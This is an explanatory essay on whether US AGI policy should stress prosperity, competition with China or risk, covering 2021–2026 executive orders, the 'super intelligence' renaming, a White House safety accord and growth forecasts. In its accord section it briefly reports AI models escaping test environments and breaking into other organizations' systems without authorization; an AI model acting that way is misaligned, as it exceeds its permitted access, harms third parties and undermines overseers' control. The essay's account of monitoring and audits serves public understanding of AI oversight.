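# Should US policy on artificial general intelligence be framed around competitiveness and prosperity or around risk?

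## What the dispute is about, and how official language has changed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. In the United States, officials, companies and advocates disagree about how to present AGI policy to the public. Some would emphasize the benefits to the country, mainly economic growth and a lead over China. Others would emphasize the risks of deliberate misuse, accidents, and loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. People on opposite sides sometimes defend the same measure in different words, so how a policy is framed and what it does need to be considered separately.

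The meaning of AGI is part of the disagreement. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, applies the term to systems "generally smarter than humans," while its chief executive, Sam Altman, has called it "not a super useful term." The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) quotes both remarks in its account of a September 2025 meeting at the US Capitol. About 80 people from government, research, industry and civil society attended. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, co-hosted and funded the event, so the attendees probably leaned toward caution.

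One speaker there described AGI as general cognitive labor that can grow without limit, like millions of programmers held back only by the supply of computing power. Another spoke of "deception machines" that would leave governments and militaries in lasting confusion about what is true. A third said AGI's defining ability was to "automate the process of automation," meaning to speed up AI research itself. None of these descriptions is neutral, because a politician who pictures millions of programmers will talk about productivity, while one who pictures a deception machine will talk about defense.

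Many participants at the meeting preferred to define AGI by thresholds that matter to a government, such as the ability to work alone over long periods or to automate research and development. It is deeply uncertain when AI systems will cross these thresholds, and past forecasts have been unreliable. Several participants observed, however, that many experts' estimates of the time remaining had kept getting shorter as the systems improved. Some also warned that even partial advances in reasoning could have outsized effects, such as enabling people without expertise to develop weapons of mass destruction, so governments have reason to prepare before anyone agrees that AGI has arrived.

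The related term "superintelligence" ordinarily means AI far more capable than any person in nearly every field. But since September 2026 the US government has used "super intelligence," in two words, for AI of every kind.

### One policy under three descriptions

Framing an issue means choosing which of its features to stress, which affects what problem a policy seems to solve. An opportunity framing presents AGI policy mainly as a way to achieve economic gain and national leadership. Its most combative version, the race framing, describes AI as a contest with China that one side wins. A risk framing presents AGI policy mainly as a way to prevent misuse, accidents and loss of control.

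A law could require developers to submit every new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) for safety tests before release.

President Donald Trump's executive order of June 2026 on AI and cybersecurity encourages developers to give the government early access to their models, but this is voluntary. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026), nothing in the order may "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) traces a two-week delay in the signing to worries about overregulation, and the final text asks for 30 days of early access where earlier drafts had asked for 90. Someone who thinks policy should aim to keep the US ahead can object that even the shorter period slows developers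 down.

A supporter can call the same law a safeguard and count the days spent testing as a benefit to the public. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make government approval a condition of releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts it among three serious bills before Congress that would set up a regulator with the power to block dangerous models.

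Legal requirements can also become a mark of quality. AI companies agreed to outside audits in September 2026, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said they wanted to give "the American people and our customers confidence that the technology works" as intended (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'*, 2026). Those audits were voluntary, but a company could say the same of compulsory tests, much as carmakers advertise good scores in government crash tests.

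The engineers running the tests would do the same work in all three cases, but that doesn't make the descriptions equally good. If a test can stop a release, a speaker who mentions only customer confidence has left that out, and one who mentions only the delay has left out the problems the test might catch.

### Three questions that are often run together

Much of the argument over framing is confused because people answer one question with evidence about another.

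The dispute is partly about facts and forecasts: how soon AGI might arrive, how much it would add to the economy, how likely it is to escape control, and how far behind China is. Framing can't settle these questions, although a speaker's choice of framing often depends on how they answer them.

People also disagree about which policy is right. That depends on values as well as facts, since two people who agree on every forecast can still disagree about how much danger a given gain would justify. People with different forecasts can also agree on policy. The Federation of American Scientists reports that at the Capitol meeting, some participants expected AGI within the decade, more skeptical participants expected it in ten to twenty years, and others thought the concept too incoherent to deserve a policymaker's sustained attention. Participants still broadly supported what they called "no-regrets"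 steps, which would be worth taking on almost any forecast, such as building the government's ability to test models for itself.

The remaining question is what officials and advocates should say in public. That depends on what persuades people, how the message affects its audience (telling two countries that they are in a race may cause them to race), and what honesty requires. An official might believe that AGI could escape human control, favor building it quickly anyway because a less careful rival would otherwise build it first, and speak in public only about jobs. That would be logically consistent, but it might not be candid.

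Keeping the questions apart helps avoid some mistaken inferences. A poll can show that voters like to hear about prosperity, but it is not evidence that AGI is safe. Even if there is a good argument that AGI is dangerous, talking about danger may not produce better laws. The American record since 2021 also makes it fairly clear that what a government says about AI is a poor guide to what it does.

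### Official wording from 2021 to mid-2026

Most of the official documents concern AI in general and seldom mention AGI by name, but they still set the terms in which Washington discusses AGI.

Official language on AI first emphasized competition. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, warned in its *Final Report* (2021) that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." Half the report was about winning the technology competition with China. The commissioners treated safety as compatible with competition, and included a chapter on establishing justified confidence in AI systems because they reasoned that soldiers and officials will not use tools they cannot trust.

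President Joe Biden gave safety more prominence. His executive order of October 30, 2023 was titled *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). Its opening sentence describes AI as having potential for both promise and peril. The order also required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their safety tests to the government.

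Trump revoked that order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his new term, and three days later signed a replacement called *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The new order makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security (Federal Register, 2025). This policy statement keeps security but drops safety and trustworthiness, and the word "barriers" in the title recasts the earlier safeguards as obstacles.

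The administration kept to that approach for the rest of 2025. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In June the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In July the administration released an AI Action Plan that coupled deregulation with firmer export controls (legal limits on selling advanced chips and related technology abroad). It also issued an order that the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) summarizes as keeping models with "ideological biases" out of federal use. In November Trump's order on AI for science, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), declared that America was "in a race for global technology dominance." In December his order against state AI laws, *Ensuring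 a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), described Biden's policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry."

The June 2026 order was the first sign of a change. It brought risk back into official language as "security," a word the administration had never stopped using. Its stated policy is to promote "AI innovation and security" together with the private sector (Federal Register, 2026), and most of its provisions concern defending computer networks. The order still refers to "global AI dominance," but Washington Technology interpreted it as an attempt to balance a pro-innovation agenda against growing fear of catastrophic cyberattacks carried out with AI.

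### The autumn of 2026

In September 2026 the administration's language began to shift quickly, and not always in one direction. On September 14 Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax," the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). At the time, people in both industry and government were calling for a pause on the most advanced AI development.

The following week Trump proposed a new name for the technology. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, he told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" made AI sound fake, then asked followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence." "Super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and Stanciuc found no sign of any other consultation in the eventual order. The name "artificial intelligence" dates from 1955,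 when the computer scientist John McCarthy used it in a proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College.

*'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) points out that the new name was already a term of art. On September 23, six days before the renaming became official, two progressive lawmakers, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, proposed to ban superintelligence, which Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes as one type of AI. The renaming made the same word the executive branch's preferred name for everything from chatbots to weather models.

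Trump signed the order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, on September 29. It tells federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes another clause, which says the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old terms in any applicable setting. The stated reason is that today's leading systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence" and increasingly amplify human ingenuity, so the 70-year-old name no longer fits.

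The law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, explains that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording, and that SI in the order covers whatever federal law already defines as AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals people have set, including spam filters. Dickey (2026), in *AI by any other name?*, a note for privacy and compliance lawyers, calls the immediate change linguistic and sees the practical problem as managing two vocabularies, since state laws, contracts and company policies will keep using "AI." The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary standards for the technology, has already begun to update its communications.

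The order is an unusually clear example of framing because it changes only the technology's name. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes Politico, which called the order an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development." The choice of name is ironic because people who worry about AI use "superintelligence" to name what they fear most.

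On the same day Trump and the heads of six companies signed a two-page document, the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*, whose contents belong largely to the risk framing. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies building frontier models should have:

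- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (whether it reliably pursues what its developers and users intend) during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

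The companies also promised to keep their models from hacking into other systems. Anthropic had already disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without authorization, and OpenAI and Meta had reported incidents of their own.

The accord's binding force is doubtful. It creates no new legal requirement, although according to its text it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) notes that it sets no consequences for a breach. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that companies could now "define what counts as safety," and Jeannie Paterson of the University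 of Melbourne warned that self-regulation might yield "only minimal safeguards." Those objections seem right about enforcement, but the accord still marks a change in official language. Fifteen days after the "hoax" remark, the president signed a document calling for companies to watch for misaligned models. Amodei described it as a way "to win safely," a phrase that combines the competitiveness and risk framings.

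Within a week, on October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, lists Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that the White House sees AI at least partly as a security problem.

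In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails," provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation," as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The two statements are compatible if "guardrails" means commitments like those in the accord and "regulation" means statutes with penalties. Trump did not make that distinction explicitly, and his condition about China leaves open how much delay would count as falling far behind.

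The legal meaning of the new term is also unsettled. The September order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to submit a proposed statutory definition of super intelligence, including any changes to the existing definition of AI. The period ended on November 28, and as of December 5 the White House had apparently published no draft, though Kratsios may have submitted one privately. Wiley Rein expects any proposal to build on Kratsios's September 23 speech to the UN Security Council, in which he stressed growth, scientific discovery and competitiveness, opposed new international bodies that might constrain innovation, and also pointed to American work on testing models. On November 29 the Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026), reported that Trump meant to make the term compulsory in the country. The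 report is weak evidence for any wider mandate. The order covers only the executive branch, and a rule about what private citizens may call a technology would conflict with the First Amendment.

The administration seems to have become stricter in practice than in its public language. Hashim and colleagues report that the Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, setting a deadline for one of the accord's voluntary promises. They also judge that Schiff's bill, which would require government approval before release, would in effect formalize what the administration already does. If they are right, the White House is now practicing something close to the licensing that its own June order ruled out, though it still publicly opposes robust regulation.

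## The case for leading with prosperity

Supporters of this framing believe that AI could make people richer, healthier and better educated, and that a government preoccupied with danger will postpone those gains. Most of them speak about AI in general and extend the argument to AGI without defending that step separately. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. AI's gains are large.
2. They depend on fast development and wide use.
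3. Fear of AI produces rules and refusals that delay them.
4. Delay has victims too.
5. Policy should therefore aim at benefit and treat safety as one goal among several.

Most supporters also bring up China, but these steps don't depend on it, so someone who doubts that there is a race could still accept the argument.

### The argument in its supporters' words

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gives the broadest account of the gains in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He argues that intelligence improves almost everything people care about, including health, income and creativity, so a technology that adds to human intelligence should improve all of it. He predicts a patient tutor for every child, an assistant for every scientist, faster productivity growth and higher wages, and he calls the development of AI a "moral obligation." Alan Jacobs, a humanities scholar who annotated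 the essay, objects that people have also used their intelligence to make "instruments of destruction." This is a good objection, because if AI amplifies whatever intelligence does, we should expect large effects, but only some of them will be gains.

Mark Zuckerberg puts more weight on wide use. In Meta's August 10, 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he proposes giving everyone a personal agent, free or at low cost, that works for them around the clock. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everybody had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He applies the same reasoning to business and cybersecurity. He therefore wants faster construction of power plants and data centers, fewer restrictions on training data, no new limits on open-source models, and early government access to models instead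 of a fixed review period before release.

Wide use of AI may also need public money. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out in *America Is Building AI Guardrails, But Where Is the Road Forward?* (2026) that the federal government spent roughly $40 billion to help move American medicine toward electronic records. He wants a national strategy in which the government would pick ten sectors, set targets for adoption and pay for demonstration projects. He also wants looser rules on data, antitrust and professional licensing.

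Vice President JD Vance linked fear with delay in his Paris speech. In *Remarks*, Vance (2025) said that governments discussing a new technology are often "too self-conscious, too risk averse," and that AI called for the opposite. The speech's best-known line, quoted by The Washington Times (2025), was "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." Vance also compared AI with the steam engine, as Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported in *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*. He promised that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard," that the administration would avoid regulation that "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off," that AI would stay free of ideological bias, and that its growth would benefit workers.

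Vance acknowledged that his approach did not mean all safety concerns "go out the window," according to Hodges (2025) in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that admired his approach, was less careful. Its *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* (2025) called Biden's policy "fundamentally fear-based," which is hard to reconcile with an executive order that opened by describing AI's promise as well as its peril.

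Vance's evidence that rules lead companies to refuse customers was that some small companies block European users to avoid the cost of complying with Europe's privacy law. The example is real, but safety tests for frontier models might not have a similar effect. Castro believes that gloomy talk from politicians also discourages people from investing in AI and using it. He cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which 84% of Chinese respondents said they were excited about AI, against 38% of Americans. He offers no evidence that politicians' speeches caused the gap.

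Andreessen made the point about delay most harshly in a manifesto of October 2023. Fortune (2023) quoted his claims that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that preventing a life-saving AI from existing "is a form of murder." The magazine's writer asked whether anyone was seriously calling for AI to slow down in medicine, and also raised the lives that AI might end. Andreessen exaggerates, but his moral point is sound. It is easier to notice the people a bad drug injures than the people who die waiting for a good one, and the same is likely to be true of AI. Both groups should count, though that doesn't settle how much danger would justify a given delay.

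Castro reaches the conclusion by comparing AI with older fields of policy. Transportation officials try to reduce accidents while promoting mobility and trade, and health officials consider safety while trying to help people live longer. OpenAI's *AI in America* (2025), an economic blueprint, makes a similar comparison with cars. It says the federal government helped early carmakers by overriding "a state-by-state tangle of roads and rules," and asks for "common-sense rules of the road" that apply nationwide. Under its proposal, companies that worked with national security agencies on testing their models would receive preemption, meaning federal policy would override state laws on the same risks.

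These comparisons seem right about the purpose of policy, since people judge hospitals by more than the harm they avoid. But they leave open how strict the rules should be. American drug companies need government approval before selling a new medicine, and aircraft makers need certification before their airliners can carry passengers. Yet Congress didn't provide for national car safety standards until 1966, when about 50,000 Americans were dying on the roads each year. Someone could fully accept Castro's conclusion and still vote for the approval requirement in Senator Schiff's bill.

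### How much growth AI could bring

The argument depends mostly on its first step, because small gains would not justify much haste. The White House Council of Economic Advisers collected nine estimates of AI's effect on the economy in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026). The estimate by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, is among the lowest. Goldman Sachs's estimate is near the middle, and those by Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues, writing for the Bank for International Settlements, are much higher. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, modeled an economy in which machines can do everything people can.

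| Forecast | Effect on GDP | What AI replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | 0.9% to 1.6% higher after 10 years (US) | People at a small share of tasks |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | 7% higher after 10 years (world) | People at some tasks |
| Aldasoro and colleagues (2024) | 20% to 45% higher after 10 years (US) | People at some tasks, with effects in every sector |
| Hanson (2001) | Growth of at least 45% every year (world) | People at all tasks |

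Hanson's figure is a yearly growth rate, while the others are changes in the economy's size over a decade. At 45% a year, an economy doubles in less than two years and reaches about 41 times its original size after ten.

Acemoglu multiplies the share of the economy's work that AI will change by the average saving on that work. He starts from an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, and assumes that businesses will find it worthwhile to automate about 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He puts the average cost saving on them at about 14.4%. The result is 0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, a rise of 0.66% over a decade in total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labor and capital. The effect on GDP is somewhat larger because higher productivity attracts investment.

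The weak point in Acemoglu's estimate is the 4.6% share, which he drew from studies of what AI could do in 2023 and earlier. If the true share is five times higher, the estimate should be five times higher too. Alvin Graylin (2026), in *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, relies on Acemoglu's estimate to argue that forecasts of enormous growth are wrong. But Graylin, a technology executive who now studies the economics of AI at Stanford, also writes that AI can already displace more than 80% of workers' tasks in several industries. Both claims can be true only if businesses are very slow to adopt the AI already available to them.

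Hanson derives explosive growth by removing a limit on investment. A common model of an economy is Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a), where Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labor, A is productivity, and a is a number between 0 and 1. If L stays fixed, each addition to K raises output by less than the last, just as a tenth computer adds little to an office with nine workers. If machines can do all the work, each new machine adds to L as well as K. Output then grows in proportion to the number of machines, and owners can use the extra output to build more of them.

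The largest gap in the table therefore comes from whether AI replaces people at some tasks or at all of them. Vance told the Paris summit that AI "will never replace human beings," but explosive growth of the kind Hanson describes happens because machines replace workers, so a politician can't consistently promise both. The Council avoids this conflict by leaving AGI mostly out of its report. That is reasonable for economists who want to work with current data, but it means that the White House's figures for ordinary AI are of little use for estimating the benefits of AGI.

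The Council also argues that the most cautious forecasts already look too low. AI investment raised GDP at an annualized rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025, which the Council describes as "seemingly ruling out the lowest few estimates." That doesn't follow, because spending on data centers counts toward GDP during construction, whether or not the finished buildings make anyone more productive. The Council notes in a footnote that the figure comes before any gains in productivity.

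Forecasters who consider AGI directly expect growth between the extremes. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, an April 2026 survey by Karger and colleagues that Graylin describes, asked economists, AI industry professionals, policy researchers, experienced forecasters and the public about American growth. The median forecast in every group was about 2.5% a year through 2030, compared with an official long-run projection of 1.7%. In a scenario where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year from 2025 to 2050, and the median AI expert expected 5.3%.

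Growth of 3.5% is about twice the official projection, and 5.3% is about three times as high, although Graylin presents these numbers as modest and writes that none of them doubles the trend. Over 25 years, an economy growing at 1.7% becomes about one and a half times as large, while one growing at 5.3% becomes more than three and a half times as large. So the first premise depends on AI taking over a large share of work and on businesses adopting it, but not on explosive growth.

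The difference between "most tasks" and "all tasks" may explain why even the AI experts' estimates were so far below Hanson's. When machines make some work nearly free, the remaining work takes up more of the economy and limits its growth. Graylin gives the example of a string quartet, which takes four musicians as long to play today as in 1800.

### What AI has delivered so far

Measured gains in particular workplaces are much larger than Acemoglu's estimate for the whole economy. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant to suggest replies during live chats. The company introduced it in stages, so the study could compare agents who had the assistant with agents still waiting for it. Agents who used it resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and less experienced agents gained most.

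Graylin, Elisa Pereira and Erik Brynjolfsson examined 51 corporate AI projects for *The Enterprise AI Playbook* (2026), interviewing organizations with more than a million employees in total. The median productivity gain was 71% where AI worked independently and passed difficult cases to a person, and 30% where a person had to approve its work. These figures probably overstate AI's typical benefit, because the study covered only successful projects. Companies may also give AI more freedom on easier work, so human approval may not explain the whole gap.

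The same study supports the second premise and weakens the third. Of the hardest problems companies faced, 77% involved managing change, cleaning up data and redesigning how people worked. If organizations are the main obstacle to using AI, lighter regulation would speed up AI's benefits less than Vance and Andreessen suggest.

Medicine offers better evidence of direct benefit, including a large randomized trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports results for about 106,000 women. For half of them, AI software rated each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas, usually sending low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two. For the other half, two radiologists read each scan without AI. Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the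 other, with no increase in false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, although this could be due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to a January 2026 report by the news service ecancer. The trial has not yet shown that AI reduces deaths, but its results are a strong reason to use the software.

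Drug development shows more clearly what delay can mean. Insilico Medicine used generative AI to find rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. In a 12-week trial, 71 patients received the drug or a placebo (Xu, Ren and colleagues, *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, 2025). The amount of air that patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 milliliters at the highest dose and fell by 20 milliliters on the placebo. The result is promising but far from secure, because each of those groups had fewer than 20 patients. The company began a larger trial on September 9, 2026, and its lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well (Insilico Medicine, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*, 2026).

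If the drug works, people will die during those years who might have lived. But the wait is for clinical trials, which would be necessary under any AI policy. Zuckerberg sees this problem and asks the government to approve new treatments faster. Neither the screening software nor Insilico's drug-design system is the kind of frontier model that people want to pause, so a pause would not obviously have delayed either one. The argument about delay applies to AGI only if general systems would produce cures that specialized ones can't, or produce them much sooner. That is plausible, since a system that could do a scientist's whole job would help in every field at once, but it is a forecast, and these trials are not evidence for it.

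### Whose prosperity?

A country can grow richer while many of its people do not. The consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge wrote in *Hopes and Fears for President Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025), "Winning the AI race is only important if the American people are the winners."

So far, layoffs that companies blame on AI are few by national standards. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off more than a million people in an ordinary month. The bank also estimates that construction employment tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend. Zuckerberg writes in his Meta essay that teachers in Richland Parish, Louisiana, where Meta is building a large data center, received a $50,000 bonus this year from the extra tax revenue.

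These numbers are not conclusive. Companies choose which layoffs to attribute to AI, and a layoff count misses the people they never hire. Graylin cites a Stanford study finding that early-career workers were already losing ground in occupations exposed to AI. Construction jobs also end when the building is finished. Goldman sees AI weighing on jobs in marketing, graphic design and customer service, and those workers can't quickly become electricians in Louisiana.

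Andreessen answers more generally that people who fear mass unemployment assume there is a fixed amount of work to do. He argues that when machines make goods cheaper, customers spend the savings on other things, and the businesses that supply those things hire people. Leaders of the Hoover Institution's Prosperity Program make the same point from history, arguing that electrification and cars changed work without abolishing it. They also want the government to help pay for retraining.

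The historical argument is good for technologies that do some of what people do, but weaker for AGI, which could also do much of the new work. Andreessen argues that if AI replaced all human labor, prices would collapse, consumers would buy more, and the cycle would start again. But most people get their spending power from wages, and he doesn't explain where it would come from if nobody needed to hire them.

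Zuckerberg has a better reply, which is that computing power will always be finite, so it will make sense to use AI where it is most valuable and leave other work to people. This argument, which economists call comparative advantage, is a sound reason to expect that some work will remain. It doesn't guarantee that the work will pay enough to live on, because an employer won't pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same job. Zuckerberg himself expects a "much harder transition" if the companies focused on automating office work take the lead.

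Graylin also describes a model by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas, *The AI Layoff Trap*, in which competition makes the problem worse. A company that replaces its workers keeps all of the savings on wages. Its former workers then spend less, but the lost sales are spread across all N firms in the market, so the company bears only 1/N of them. Every firm therefore has a reason to automate more than is good for firms as a group. Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation would correct this, and Graylin suggests a surcharge on commercial AI use to pay for income support and retraining. The conclusion depends on laid-off workers not soon finding work at similar pay, and Andreessen denies that they would have this difficulty.

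Both sides expect the benefits of AI to spread beyond the companies that develop it. Andreessen argues that a company makes the most money by selling to everyone, so competition will drive prices down and customers will receive most of the value. Graylin, who thinks the race to build AGI is a mistake, also expects the benefits to pass from AI developers to the businesses that use their products, and eventually to consumers. Startups are already challenging Google in search, according to the Hoover paper.

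For now, though, Graylin thinks the money is going mainly to shareholders, chip suppliers and infrastructure owners. He reports that gains on stakes in private AI companies made up nearly 60% of Alphabet's and Amazon's income in the first quarter of 2026.

Critics of Zuckerberg's essay doubt that he is a neutral judge of who should benefit from AI. Chan and Ortutay's *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (2026) reports one critic's view that if everyone used Meta's AI, only Meta would gain. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* (2026) points out that the essay omits advertising, the business that pays for Meta's AI and brought in $59.36 billion in a single quarter. The omission matters because Zuckerberg promises free AI agents that know their users intimately, and free services need a source of income.

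In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open source approach on AI* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, rejects Meta's path as one of "human replacement and disempowerment." If he is right, cheap access to AI would not be enough, because people could own excellent tools and still have little bargaining power.

The public also shares the financial risk. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks to the global financial system. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, and the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, 2026). As an example of the circularity, Graylin describes cloud companies investing in AI developers, which then sign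 large contracts to buy computing power from the cloud companies.

Supporters can answer that a crash would not destroy the technology. The Council of Economic Advisers accepts that some AI investments will lose money but focuses on the long run. The internet is a precedent. Shares in Cisco, which sold equipment for building it, fell by more than 86% after March 2000 and did not recover until December 2025, but the internet kept spreading and benefiting its users.

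But borrowed money spreads losses more widely than shares do. When Cisco's share price collapsed, its shareholders bore most of the loss, whereas bonds and loans that go bad can hurt banks, insurers and pension funds. In its 2025 blueprint, OpenAI also asked for "federal backstops" for major AI infrastructure, including government commitments to buy what it produces and support for its borrowing. Such support could help get useful power plants built. But taxpayers would bear part of the losses if demand fell short, and the blueprint does not propose giving them a share of the profits if the projects succeeded.

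## The case for leading with competition against China

The argument from competition is that the United States should not let China get AGI first, however valuable AGI turns out to be. This can persuade people who are unmoved by promises of better medicine and higher wages, because someone who expects little from AI can still fear what a rival country would do with it.

Senior officials often make this argument. In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead. Two days later Representative Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, described America as the "superhero" of the contest and China as the "supervillain," according to *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest* (Quaggin, 2026). So, like the risk framing, the race framing appeals to fear, but mainly fear of a foreign government rather than of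 the technology.

### The argument at its strongest

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) predicts that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem", which includes chips, models and the software built on them, will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. An early lead can last because switching suppliers is expensive once a hospital or bank has built its systems around one supplier's technology. David Sacks, who signed the plan as Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said the United States had to win the AI race to remain the leading economic and military power, according to the law firm Katten in *White House Reveals AI Action Plan*.

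The leading country would also influence which values AI systems express. Chinese rules require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values," and the Action Plan directs the Commerce Department to study how closely Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points. The two countries do differ here, but the plan weakens the contrast. It backs the administration's ban on federal use of ideologically biased models and calls for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from federal guidelines on AI risk. Foreign customers could reasonably see these measures as political too. The argument about values is strongest when American developers are free to ignore their own government's opinions.

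Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the military argument most fully in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). His example is the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks to Iraq's more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to do decades of weapons research in a few years, so a lead of one to three years in AI could become a lead of decades in arms. He thinks this would give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate all rivals. Even nuclear weapons might not protect the loser, because better sensors could find submarines and swarms of tiny drones could disable missiles.

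Research is still a long way from working weapons, however. The coalition had already built its weapons and trained people to use them, whereas a superintelligent engineer's designs would still have to go through factories and tests. Aschenbrenner expects robots to speed up the factories but admits that unknown frictions could slow everything down. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei makes the more modest claim that the stakes are too high to rely on nuclear deterrence against very powerful AI, though he isn't sure it would fail. This claim is easier to defend and is enough to support the argument.

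Proponents also claim that China is close enough to win. In January 2025, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded to continue the work of the national security commission he had chaired, addressed a memo to the president titled *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*. The memo credits the United States with better models and chips, and with almost nine times as much private investment in AI as China in 2023. But it describes China as better organized to pursue AGI, and notes that China generated about twice as much electricity in 2022. Aschenbrenner likewise thinks China could build power plants and data centers faster than the United States and steal the algorithms it lacked.

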